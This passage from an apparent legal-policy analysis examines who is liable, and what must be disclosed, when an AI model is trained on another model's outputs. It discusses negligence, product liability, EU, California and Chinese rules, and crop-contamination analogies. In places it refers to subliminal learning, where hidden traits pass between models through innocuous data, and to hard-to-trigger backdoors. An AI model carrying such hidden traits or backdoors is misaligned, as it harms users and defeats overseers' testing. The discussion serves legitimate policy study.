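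In a longer chain of models, a court would also have to decide whether to measure a model's dependence on the one immediately before it or on the first. Suppose B takes 60% of its training data from A's model, C takes 60% from B's, and D takes 60% from C's. Each model depends heavily on the one before it, but only about 22% of D's data traces back to A if we attribute each model's outputs to its sources in proportion to their share of its training data. If the court measured D's dependence on C, the taint could pass down the chain indefinitely.

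Innocent developers would bear much of the burden. B may have relied on a vendor's false label, or on an open licence that A had no reason to doubt. Court cases are also slow. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and the court decided the appeal more than six years later, by which time a language model could have many generations of descendants. B's exposure may also depend on A's litigation strategy. B would be exposed if A fought and lost, but the presumption might never apply if A settled before a final judgment, as Anthropic did in *Bartz*.

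Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge Lemley's earlier warning that a rigid rule of this kind could punish valuable products that don't infringe. They respond that developers would have a chance to rebut and that remedies would be graduated. These safeguards would help a developer that kept good records, but a small company might abandon a lawful model because it couldn't afford to prove where every dataset came from. A fairer version would protect developers that made reasonable checks before training and require them to act only once they learned of the problem.

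### What copyright could do about misalignment

Copyright protects expression regardless of whether it makes a model safer. An original sentence that gives deadly medical advice qualifies for protection as easily as one that gives good advice. The number sequences in the owl experiment contained no human expression to protect. The Ouroboros proposal has the same limitation, because it would presume that a well-behaved model was tainted if its teacher had trained on pirated novels and would clear a dangerous model whose sources were lawful.

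Copyright would also put the wrong people in control of the lawsuits. A copyright claim belongs to the owner of the copied work, and the patient who followed B's bad advice owns nothing that B copied. Developer A might own the copyright in its outputs in a country that protected them, but it would be very unlikely to sue B over defects in its own outputs.

Stronger rights could help by letting A, as the owner of its outputs, make safety tests a condition of training on them. That condition would apply even to developers that got the outputs from someone else, unless their training was fair use. But A could also use its copyright to keep out competitors, as developers already do with anti-training clauses.

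Current law may even encourage contamination. A model's answers usually carry much less risk of copyright claims than text by human authors, so a cautious developer has a legal reason to replace books and articles with another model's outputs, even if it knows less about the flaws those outputs might pass on. This incentive will shrink if courts accept the Justice Department's view of fair use, which would make human text safer to use, but it would grow if they applied *Ross* broadly to language models.

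## Who could be made to pay for the harm?

The patient who followed B's advice about the two medicines has a reasonable claim against B and a much weaker one against A. B would find it hard to recover its own losses from A, because courts rarely make one business pay for carelessly causing another purely financial harm. These are predictions, since no court appears to have decided a case in which one developer's outputs damaged another's model.

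### The patient's claim against B

In the United States, the patient would probably sue B for negligence under state law. To win, the patient would have to prove that B owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury was a foreseeable kind of harm that the law compensates.

Duty should be the easiest element to establish. Under the usual American rule, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury owes reasonable care to the people at risk. AI companies contest this. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would not help B much, because its user asked about medicines and followed the answer, and no third party committed a crime.

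Breach depends on which precautions were reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose B's data had a 2% chance of teaching its model a dangerous medical error that would cause $5 million of injuries. The expected harm is $100,000, so B was careless if it skipped a $20,000 test that would have caught the error. But B did not have to pay pharmacists $400,000 to read all 50,000 answers. Juries seldom get numbers this precise, but lawyers make the same kind of comparison.

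The patient must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury. If the flaw passed to B's model through text that never mentioned medicines, B couldn't have found it by reading the text, so the bleeding wasn't caused by B's failure to read it, though it may well have been caused by B's failure to ask the finished model about common drug combinations.

B could argue that the patient's decision to take both medicines came between B's carelessness and the injury, but B offered the assistant so that people could use its answers. If the patient ignored a warning on the packet, most states would reduce the compensation rather than deny it. Internal bleeding is a physical injury, which negligence law plainly covers.

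The patient only has to show that B released an unsafe assistant without reasonable care. They never have to prove that the flaw came from A, so they avoid the problems with watermarks, fingerprints and missing logs.

Recent suits likewise target the company that ran the chatbot. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix counted eight new complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

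B might also argue that its assistant's answers are protected speech. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) predicted that the First Amendment would be a serious obstacle to claims over harmful AI output. It also discussed Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, but B has a weak claim to that protection because its model writes new text. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. The case settled before anyone could appeal that point.

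### Is a chatbot a product?

The patient could add a product liability claim, which in some cases succeeds without proof of carelessness. American law is unclear about whether such claims cover a chatbot's advice.

The most difficult precedent for the patient is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the book's ideas and expression were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check its accuracy. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like instruments.

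In *Garcia*, the judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. This distinction is hard to apply to B, because the patient would blame the assistant's design and testing, and B would answer that the harm came from a false sentence about medicine. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*, written from the defence side, describes whether AI is a product as an open question and notes that courts have adopted no general theory of duty or defect for AI.

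A plaintiff can win without settling this question. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, even though the court declined to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, so the patient should plead negligence as well.

### The patient's claim against A

If B is small, bankrupt or abroad, the patient may need to sue A. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held Buick liable for a defective wheel it had bought from another company, because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. B is in Buick's position. The court did not decide whether the driver could have sued the wheel maker, whose position is roughly A's.

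American courts now allow claims against suppliers of parts. Under the usual component-supplier rule, a supplier is liable if the part was defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made the product defective. A plays no such role when B copies its answers without asking, but it might if B trained its model through A's fine-tuning service with help from A's engineers.

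Otherwise the patient must argue that the answers were a defective part, but if *Winter* applies, they are not products. The rule also generally protects suppliers of materials that are safe on their own and become dangerous only in someone else's design. A list of numbers that can pass on a trait only to a model with the same starting weights looks very much like such a material. An answer that tells people to combine two dangerous medicines doesn't, because it is dangerous to anyone who reads it.

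Negligence is a better claim against A, particularly for errors that are plain in the text. A already has good reason to test its medical answers to protect its own customers, and the same tests would protect B's customers, so a wider duty would add little burden. The burden would be larger for a trait that A's filters control in its own service but that passes undetected to a model trained on A's outputs, because A would have to guard against something that never harms its own users.

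A's best defense is that B chose to train on the answers, perhaps in violation of A's terms, and then released the model. As Stanford HAI noted, a model's creator can argue that someone else's fine-tuning broke the causal link. But an intervening act usually breaks that link only if it was unforeseeable, and A can hardly call training on its outputs unforeseeable when it wrote a clause forbidding it. B's failure to test may be foreseeable too. The clause still helps A argue that it took reasonable care, since forbidding a dangerous use is one way to do that. But a jury might give the clause little weight if A knew of the flaw for months and said nothing.

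### Who could have foreseen an inherited flaw?

Anyone can foresee that a model trained on wrong medical answers may give wrong medical answers. The research matters for traits that nobody can see in the text. Cloud and colleagues first released their study of subliminal learning in July 2025, so a developer that trained a model in 2024 can reasonably say that it had no warning, though a large developer that trains one today can't.

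The warning is also much stronger for developers whose models share a base. If B fine-tunes Qwen on text written by another Qwen model, B should test for inherited traits. If A runs a closed service on its own base model, it can argue that hidden transfer to B was unlikely, citing the weak results for transfer between different developers' models. A developer that releases its weights falls between these two cases, because it can expect others to build on those weights and train on the model's outputs, but it doesn't know who they are or how they train.

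A reseller that sells answers under the wrong model's name can make the danger impossible to foresee. B may have tried to avoid text from models that share its base model, but the false label would defeat that precaution.

Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and don't require the defendant to have predicted the exact mechanism. A patient could argue that unsafe advice was a foreseeable result of careless distillation, even if no one understood steering vectors. A would reply that most published experiments passed on preferences for animals, which is weak evidence that injuries from medicines were foreseeable. Either way, each new study probably adds more to B's duty than to A's, because B chooses the base model, the data and the training method, and can test the result.

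### B's claim against A and the economic loss rule

Suppose B pays the patient $1 million, spends $300,000 on retraining and loses $2 million in sales. B wants A to pay for all of it.

The main obstacle is the economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from recovering purely financial losses by suing for negligence. Garrison points out in *Understanding the Essentials of Agricultural Market Loss Litigation* that lawyers use the name for several separate limits. Judge Moran described two of them in *In Re StarLink Corn Products Liability Litigation* (2002). When a product disappoints its buyer, courts limit the buyer to claims under its contract, because it could have negotiated a warranty or a lower price. When an accident closes a bridge and nearby shops lose customers, the shops have no contract to rely on, but they usually still can't recover because courts fear speculative claims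 from an almost unlimited number of people.

B can avoid the rule if A's answers damaged B's other property. Moran's opinion shows how narrow this distinction is by comparing two faulty fire alarms. If an alarm stays silent and the building burns down, the law treats the loss of the building as economic loss, because the alarm failed to do its job. If a short circuit in the alarm starts the fire, the building counts as damaged property. B would say that A's answers were like the short circuit, because they spoiled a model that had worked well.

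This argument has two weaknesses. Fine-tuning creates a new set of weights, so B normally still has the old, undamaged set. Courts also tend to treat a part and the system around it as one product. Moran cites a case in which a pharmacy could not recover damages for data lost through a defective part of its computer system. No court has decided whether training on bad data damages a model in the legal sense, but B is unlikely to win this point.

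So B would probably lose its claim for the $2.3 million in retraining costs and lost sales. It might recover part of the $1 million, because a defendant that has paid more than its share of an injured person's compensation can often seek contribution from anyone else who was liable for the same injury. B would have to prove that the patient could have won against A, and it would recover only A's share. In states where each defendant pays only its own share from the start, the patient would have to collect the rest from A directly.

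The rule applies mainly to claims of carelessness. If A lied to B about its outputs, or deliberately altered them to damage B's model, B could plead fraud or another intentional wrong. The rule also varies between countries. German law generally excludes purely financial loss from ordinary negligence claims, but French law has no general bar, so a French court might hear a claim that an American or German court would dismiss.

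### Crop contamination as a comparison

Farmers have sued over genetically modified crops that mixed with their own. None of these cases involved software, so they are only a legal comparison, but they are the nearest examples of one producer's product contaminating many others' in ways that no contract covered.

American regulators approved StarLink, a corn with a built-in insecticide, for uses such as animal feed but not for human food. Growers planted it on up to 350,000 acres. In 2000 it turned up in food, and manufacturers recalled products such as tortillas and corn chips (Pew Charitable Trusts, *The StarLink Case*, 2001). *Two Approaches to Measuring the Economic Impact of StarLink* estimated that American growers lost between $25 million and $290 million in revenue.

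Moran's ruling distinguished the growers' claims by how StarLink could have harmed them. Farmers who had unknowingly bought contaminated seed had to rely on their contracts with the seller. Farmers could sue for property damage if their crops were contaminated by a neighbour's pollen or by mixing in storage before sale, but not if they suffered only from lower corn prices. The companies settled with the farmers in 2003 for about $110 million.

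In 2006 an unapproved experimental rice from Bayer's LibertyLink line appeared in the American long-grain supply. Other countries restricted imports of American rice, and prices fell. Farmers won several jury trials, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million.

Syngenta sold its Viptera corn in the United States, where it was legal to grow, before China had approved it. In November 2013 China began rejecting American shipments that contained it. Farmers who had never planted Viptera sued over the fall in prices. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, in *In re Syngenta* (2015), let their negligence claims proceed, stressing allegations that Syngenta had actually foreseen the harm and misled the industry. The court went further than Moran had by declining to apply the economic loss rule at that stage, even though the claimed price losses didn't depend on whether a farmer's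 own corn was contaminated. In 2017 a jury awarded Kansas farmers about $218 million, and Syngenta then settled nationwide for $1.51 billion.

An Australian case had the opposite outcome. In 2010, cut plants from Michael Baxter's genetically modified canola blew onto Steve Marsh's organic farm, and Marsh's certifier withdrew its approval. Marsh sued in the Supreme Court of Western Australia over the loss of the higher prices paid for organic produce, and the parties agreed that his losses were about A$85,000. The trial judge blamed the certifier's contract and decisions, according to FoodLegal's *Landmark GM judgment points finger at organic certifying body*. Marsh lost his appeal by two votes to one. *Organic farmer loses WA Court appeal against GMO crop neighbour* (Lederman and Mainland, 2015) explains that his choice to farm organically placed no extra duty on Baxter. The High Court then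 refused to hear the case, according to Russell Kennedy's *Marsh v Baxter*.

If B's customers left only because its training data contained a rival's text, B would be in much the same position as Marsh, because it couldn't point to a defect in the model. If tests showed that the model now gives dangerous advice, B's position would be closer to that of the StarLink farmers.

But unlike the farmers, who didn't choose the pollen, B usually chose to collect the data. A developer that buys transcripts resembles the farmer who bought contaminated seed, whom Moran left to contract law. A developer that queries A's service resembles a farmer who took plants from a neighbour's field. Scraping the web is the closest match to drifting pollen, but B's crawler still fetched the pages, and B could have filtered them or used an older crawl.

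The farmers also permanently lost clean crops, while B still has its earlier weights. StarLink's maker had specific legal duties to keep its corn out of food, but A has no similar duty to keep its outputs out of training sets. The Kansas court distinguished Syngenta from the makers of guns and phones partly because farmers who grew Viptera were using it as intended. A customer that breaches A's terms by training a rival model is not using A's model as intended.

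### The new European rules

European law is about to become much better for the patient. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault and expressly includes software. It covers AI systems that people use online as well as programs they install, and treats the developer as the manufacturer.

The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The deadline for national laws is the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Some countries may miss it. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. An assistant already on the market stays under the 1985 directive, but a later update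 that substantially modifies it can bring it under the new rules.

The patient could claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. B couldn't claim, because the directive compensates only natural persons. It also excludes purely financial loss and damage to data used for professional purposes, so it wouldn't cover B's retraining costs even if B were an individual.

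B would probably argue that its assistant supplied information, which the new directive does not treat as a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The patient would answer that an assistant is software, and that under the new directive a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. The patient's reading seems better, but no court has ruled on it.

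The rules on proof also favour the patient. Once the patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order B to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If B refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain the model's inner workings. B can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

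B can escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. If B still controls the service, the relevant knowledge includes what was learned after release. The defence won't help B with a mistake that a few questions about medicines would have exposed, but it might help with a backdoor that almost nobody would have thought to trigger.

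Suing A under the directive is harder. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and a component can be intangible, so the patient could argue that A's answers are a component of B's model. A would reply that answers are information, and that it never put them on the market as a component. No court has decided whether training data can be a component. The directive also exempts A if it released open weights without any commercial activity, although it isn't clear when a company's free release counts as non-commercial.

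If both developers are liable, the patient can collect the full amount from either, and neither can use a contract term to limit what it owes the patient. B can't reduce what it owes by blaming A, but it can seek repayment from A afterwards under national law. The disclosure rules bind the company that the patient sues, so a patient who sues only B can't use them to get A's logs or watermark key.

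A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, and businesses could have used it as well as individuals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member answered that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act regulates developers and provides for fines, but it gives an injured patient no right to compensation.

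American law may change too. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to impose civil and criminal liability on makers and users of advanced AI for its misuse. The push focuses on cyberattacks, so it may do little for a patient whose AI assistant gave bad advice.

### When a vendor sold the data

B can have a better claim against a data vendor than against A, because the vendor sold B the answers for training. If the vendor advertised them as checked by pharmacists and nobody had checked them, B can sue for breach of contract and claim its financial losses, subject to any cap on liability. American sales law also implies some promises about quality, but it covers goods, and courts may disagree about whether a downloaded dataset counts as goods.

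B might also sue for negligent misrepresentation. Many states make a business liable for financial loss if it carelessly supplies false information to guide others' business decisions and they reasonably rely on it. This liability is an important exception to the economic loss rule. The claim fits a false statement about who wrote or checked the data better than an error in one of the 50,000 answers, especially if the vendor sold the answers as unreviewed.

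The patient could also have a claim, even if they had never heard of the vendor. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), former employers wrote glowing references for a school administrator and left out accusations of sexual misconduct against him. Another school hired him, and a student there said he had assaulted her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the former employers because their misleading statements created a foreseeable risk of physical harm to others. A vendor that falsely certifies medical data creates a similar risk. Courts have not yet applied the case to training data, and the patient would have to show that B relied on the certificate and would have caught the error without it.

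### The four routes compared

The patient can sue B however B got A's answers. The route mainly affects whether anyone else might have to pay.

| Route | Likely defendant besides B | Main obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B queries A's service | A | B chose to train on the answers, perhaps in breach of A's terms | B bears its own losses; A might owe the patient a share if it knew of an obvious flaw |
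| B buys transcripts | The reseller | Finding the reseller and collecting the money | B wins on paper if the seller lied about the data; A probably pays nothing |
| B scrapes the web | A, if anyone can identify it | Proving which model wrote the text and that it caused the flaw | B pays alone |
| B runs A's open model | A | A gave the model away with a disclaimer, and EU law may exempt it | B usually pays alone, although the flaw is easiest to trace |

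The table's results are all predictions about undecided law, and they assume that B is solvent and within reach of a court. If it isn't, the patient may go uncompensated on the web route even after proving that B's model was defective, because Section 230 generally protects US websites from liability for their users' posts and A may be impossible to identify.

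## What must developers disclose about training on other models' outputs?

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must publish the names of the models they used to generate training data, but they can usually leave out the models that generated text they bought or scraped. California requires developers to state only whether they used synthetic data. China requires them to keep records of where their data came from, mainly for regulators. None of the three requires a developer to publish the flaws that may have come with another model's outputs.

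### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of what they trained each model on. These providers are companies that develop models able to do many different tasks and put them on the EU market. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Companies that release their models under open licences must publish a summary too.

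A model that entered the EU market on or after August 2, 2025 needs a summary from its first day there. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They may leave gaps in the summary if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has been able to act against providers that don't comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

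In the form's section on synthetic data, a provider reports training "directly on the outputs of another AI model", for example through distillation. If the other model is a general-purpose model on the market, the provider must name it and link to its summary where one exists. The provider only has to describe other models, including its own unreleased ones. The section also covers reinforcement learning with feedback from a model, so developer B would have to name developer A's model even if B had used it only to grade answers, as Anthropic alleges DeepSeek did with Claude.

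Providers don't have to report models that they used to clean or enrich existing data, for example by writing descriptions of images. It isn't clear whether paraphrasing a web page counts as enriching it. Free public datasets belong in another section of the disclosure, even if a model wrote them, and providers must name only the large ones. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, that the provider trained on.

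Suppose B downloads a public dataset of 50,000 answers from A's model, averaging 500 tokens each, and also trains on a trillion tokens of other public text. The answers total 25 million tokens, but B has to name only datasets larger than about 30 billion tokens. B can describe the answers in general terms, even though they may have been its entire fine-tuning set. The threshold makes more sense for copyright, which was the Commission's main concern, than for contamination.

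### When does fine-tuning make a developer a provider?

In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission proposed that a company fine-tuning someone else's model should become the provider of the modified model only if its changes took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The company then reports only the data it added and names the model it started from.

Few fine-tuning runs use anywhere near a third of the original model's training computation. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token, so an open model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it on B's 25 million tokens three times takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁸, or one 200,000th as much. So if B built its assistant on another developer's open model, B owes no summary, and the public doesn't learn that A's answers were involved. Computation is a poor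 test for this purpose, since a few thousand examples can change how a model behaves.

The one-third test doesn't apply if B trains a new model from scratch on A's outputs, because B isn't modifying A's model. B is then a provider if its own model is general-purpose. The guidelines' rough rule is that a model is general-purpose if it can generate text and took more than 10²³ operations to train. A student model with 1 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of text, would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, well below that threshold. If B fine-tunes its own base model and that model is above the threshold, B's summary must cover the fine-tuning data as well as the pretraining data.

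### What companies have published

Providers were slow to comply, and by March 2026 only four had published summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). The number rose quickly around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that grades the summaries, now counts 80 of them and lists 46 models that seem to need one but lack it.

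NVIDIA is unusually open about its source models. Its August 2026 summary for the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models lists more than 60 models that generated synthetic data, often with the exact version. These models come from Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and several other developers. NVIDIA also names eleven of its own unreleased teacher models.

Even this list doesn't include every model whose outputs may be in Nemotron's training data. NVIDIA reports two collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-1M, as public datasets, following the form's categories. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, but the only OpenAI models listed in the section on synthetic data are the two open gpt-oss models. NVIDIA may have used only the users' questions and discarded ChatGPT's answers, but the form has no question about that.

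OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names three earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI also reports using "specialized internal and third-party models" for areas where data is scarce, such as some languages and tasks, but doesn't name them. It has to name the third-party models only if they are general-purpose models on the market, and readers can't check whether they are.

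Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is vaguer still, listing only the types of source models (speech-to-text models, large language models and vision-language models). Anthropic adds that some of the synthetic data came from its own unreleased models. The rest presumably came from models on the market, which the Commission requires developers to name. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also criticises the missing names. The omission is awkward for a company that accuses others of secretly training on its model's outputs, though nothing in the summary suggests that Anthropic did the same.

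A good overall grade doesn't guarantee a useful answer about synthetic data. The tracker gives Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, the top mark for usefulness. But the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) ticks "yes" for synthetic data and leaves out the follow-up questions about which models produced it. Outsiders may be able to identify those models from the datasets, which the institute says it is publishing. The tracker gives DeepSeek-V4 a D+. In the model's technical documentation, DeepSeek (2026) attributes its question-and-answer data to its own research team, with a small part possibly based on users' input, and mentions no other company's model.

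Readers are supposed to be able to follow links from one model's summary to the summaries of its sources. For now, many of those sources have no summary to link to. The tracker lists none from Alibaba, whose Qwen models make up more of NVIDIA's list than any other company's models. Some of those Qwen models are old enough that Alibaba has until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

### California's AB 2013

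California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the law requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics. One topic is whether the developer used synthetic data generation. The developer can choose whether to explain what the synthetic data was for, and this topic doesn't cover which model wrote the data.

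Some answers are correspondingly short. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* includes the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." The twelve topics also include the sources or owners of the datasets, and a court could read "sources" to include the model that generated the data. Inflection AI doesn't interpret the word that way in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), where the entry on sources mentions "synthetic distilled data" but no teacher model.

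The California law reaches developers that the EU rules miss. It covers anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, and fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification. California would require B to post a statement even if B had built its assistant on another company's open model, though one sentence about synthetic data might be enough.

Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It brought claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). On March 4, 2026, a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to suspend the law, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win (Insurance Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). In May, xAI asked a federal appeals court to reverse the decision, calling it "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI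 Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, predicted in July that the appeals court would rule later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

### China's rules on data sources

China relies more on disclosure to regulators than on public disclosure. Its Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers to use training data and base models from lawful sources. If a regulator asks, the developer must explain the source, scale and type of its training data.

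A technical standard from February 2024, which later became a national standard, adds that developers must keep the licence for an open dataset and the contract for a bought one. They must also refuse commercial data if the seller can't vouch for its source, quality and safety. This rule suits contamination better than anything in the EU form because it makes the buyer check before training. A developer that bought secretly saved conversations with Claude would struggle to comply.

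The same standard requires developers to inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand and to find at least 96% of them acceptable. It is aimed mainly at illegal and politically sensitive content. If 1,500 of A's 50,000 answers were dangerous, the dataset would probably still pass B's inspection, since the other 97% is fine. Inspection also can't find a trait that isn't visible in the text.

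### What B would have to report on each route

The EU form produces quite different results depending on how B obtained A's outputs, assuming that B counts as a provider.

| Route | Where B reports the outputs | Must B name A's model? |
|---|---|---|
| B queries A's service | Synthetic data | Yes |
| B buys transcripts | Private data from third parties | No, unless the seller generated them for B |
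| B scrapes the web | Crawled data | No |
| B runs A's open model | Synthetic data | Yes |

The rule on bought data creates a perverse incentive, because B can disclose less by buying transcripts than by querying A's service itself. If B queries the service, it knows which model it used and must name it. If B buys a finished collection of transcripts, it knows less about them and can describe them in general terms. It doesn't have to name the model, and it has to name the dataset only if the dataset is publicly known. If the seller generated the answers at B's request, B must name the model, but it may have only the seller's word for which model that was.

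Developers can't report another model's text if it is unmarked and they don't recognise it. DeepSeek disclosed more than the EU form requires when it said that its crawled pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It also said in that disclosure, as quoted by Stanford CRFM, that it didn't intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pretraining. A careful developer often can't say much more than that about a web crawl, at least until machine-readable marks on generated text become common.

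A list of the websites a developer scraped would help outsiders estimate how much chatbot output is in its training data, because some forums are full of pasted chatbot answers. The Commission asks developers to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content scraped, and asks small companies for less. In early August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had listed the specific sites it crawled. NVIDIA's summary, dated three days later, lists two, github.com and youtube.com.

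Disclosure works best for open models, because B knows exactly what it ran. On the form, B also names the model it modified, if any, so a reader can see when, for example, B's teacher and starting point were both Qwen. In the experiments on subliminal learning, hidden traits passed most easily between models matched in this way.

### Why naming the source model isn't enough

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares data disclosure to nutrition labels, which give buyers clear, easy-to-understand information. Listing salt on a label is useful because people know what eating too much of it does. Disclosing that a model was trained on GPT-5.5's outputs is less useful, because nobody knows how too much of that data affects a model.

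The owl experiment shows that a teacher model's name can reveal little about its outputs. The researchers used an instruction to give the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, a preference for owls. Without that instruction, the same model would have produced harmless numbers, and a summary that named GPT-4.1 nano would have been accurate for both datasets. The provider of a commercial service may also fix or introduce a flaw without changing the model's public name.

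B could add the exact version of A's model, the dates the model generated the answers, and the instructions B gave it. These details would matter most after someone discovered a flaw. If A learned that its model had given bad advice about medicines between March and June, B could check whether its data came from those months, much as a food company uses batch numbers in a recall. It would also help to know whether B used the answers in pretraining or fine-tuning, and whether it trained on the model's output probabilities or only on its text.

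B's filters and its tests of the finished model matter too. *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticises AB 2013 for requiring developers to disclose when they began using datasets but not what they did to filter out dangerous material. EU providers must describe how they remove illegal content, but a wrong answer about two medicines isn't usually illegal.

B can't report a defect that A hasn't disclosed. The AI Act requires many providers to explain their models' capabilities and limits to companies that build those models into their own products. B isn't building A's model into a product when it trains on A's answers, so A owes B no such explanation. A recall would need a second duty requiring A to publish serious flaws, with the versions and dates affected.

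### Trade secrets and self-incrimination

Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. xAI argued in its complaint that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The objection has some merit, because finding out which teacher model works best for which skill takes expensive experiments that a rival could skip by reading the disclosure.

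The Commission tried to meet this objection by not asking for the exact mix of data. A rival that reads NVIDIA's list learns which 60-odd models NVIDIA used, but not how much each contributed or what it contributed to. NVIDIA was evidently willing to publish that much, but it has less to lose than a company that sells access to a model, because it gives these models away and earns its money from chips. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that the Commission conceded too much and diluted the transparency needed to hold providers accountable.

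A more serious problem is that this kind of disclosure can incriminate the developer. If A's terms forbid training on its outputs and B names A's model in a public summary, B gives A the evidence that A would otherwise find hardest to get. An honest developer therefore risks a lawsuit or a closed account, which a dishonest one may avoid by writing only "third-party models". Some disclosures are innocent, though. NVIDIA lists Google's Gemini 3, for example, and although Google's API terms ban using Gemini to develop competing models, NVIDIA may have had permission or a different contract.

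The law gives B little protection. In the United States, the constitutional right against self-incrimination covers only people and only crimes, so it doesn't apply to a company that broke a contract. (xAI's Fifth Amendment claim is about the taking of property.) EU law gives companies narrow protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission couldn't force a company to admit an infringement that the Commission had to prove. That rule probably wouldn't help B, because a breach of A's terms is a private matter between A and B.

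Confidential reporting could solve much of this problem. B would tell a regulator which model it had used, while the public summary would say only that it was a commercial model. If A reported a flaw, the regulator could warn every developer that had trained on the affected version, without telling A who they were. The EU already has part of such a system. The AI Act requires most providers to keep technical documentation that includes where their training data came from, and the AI Office can demand to see it.

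American aviation offers a precedent. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. A developer that discovers A's answers in its web crawl, or in data that a vendor mislabelled, is in a similar position. But A could fairly object if a developer that deliberately trained a rival model on A's outputs became immune from suit by reporting it. Lawmakers could instead stop A from using the report as evidence in a contract case, while leaving A free to prove the breach in other ways and letting an injured user's lawyers see the report.

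## Do labels and watermarks keep model outputs out of training data?

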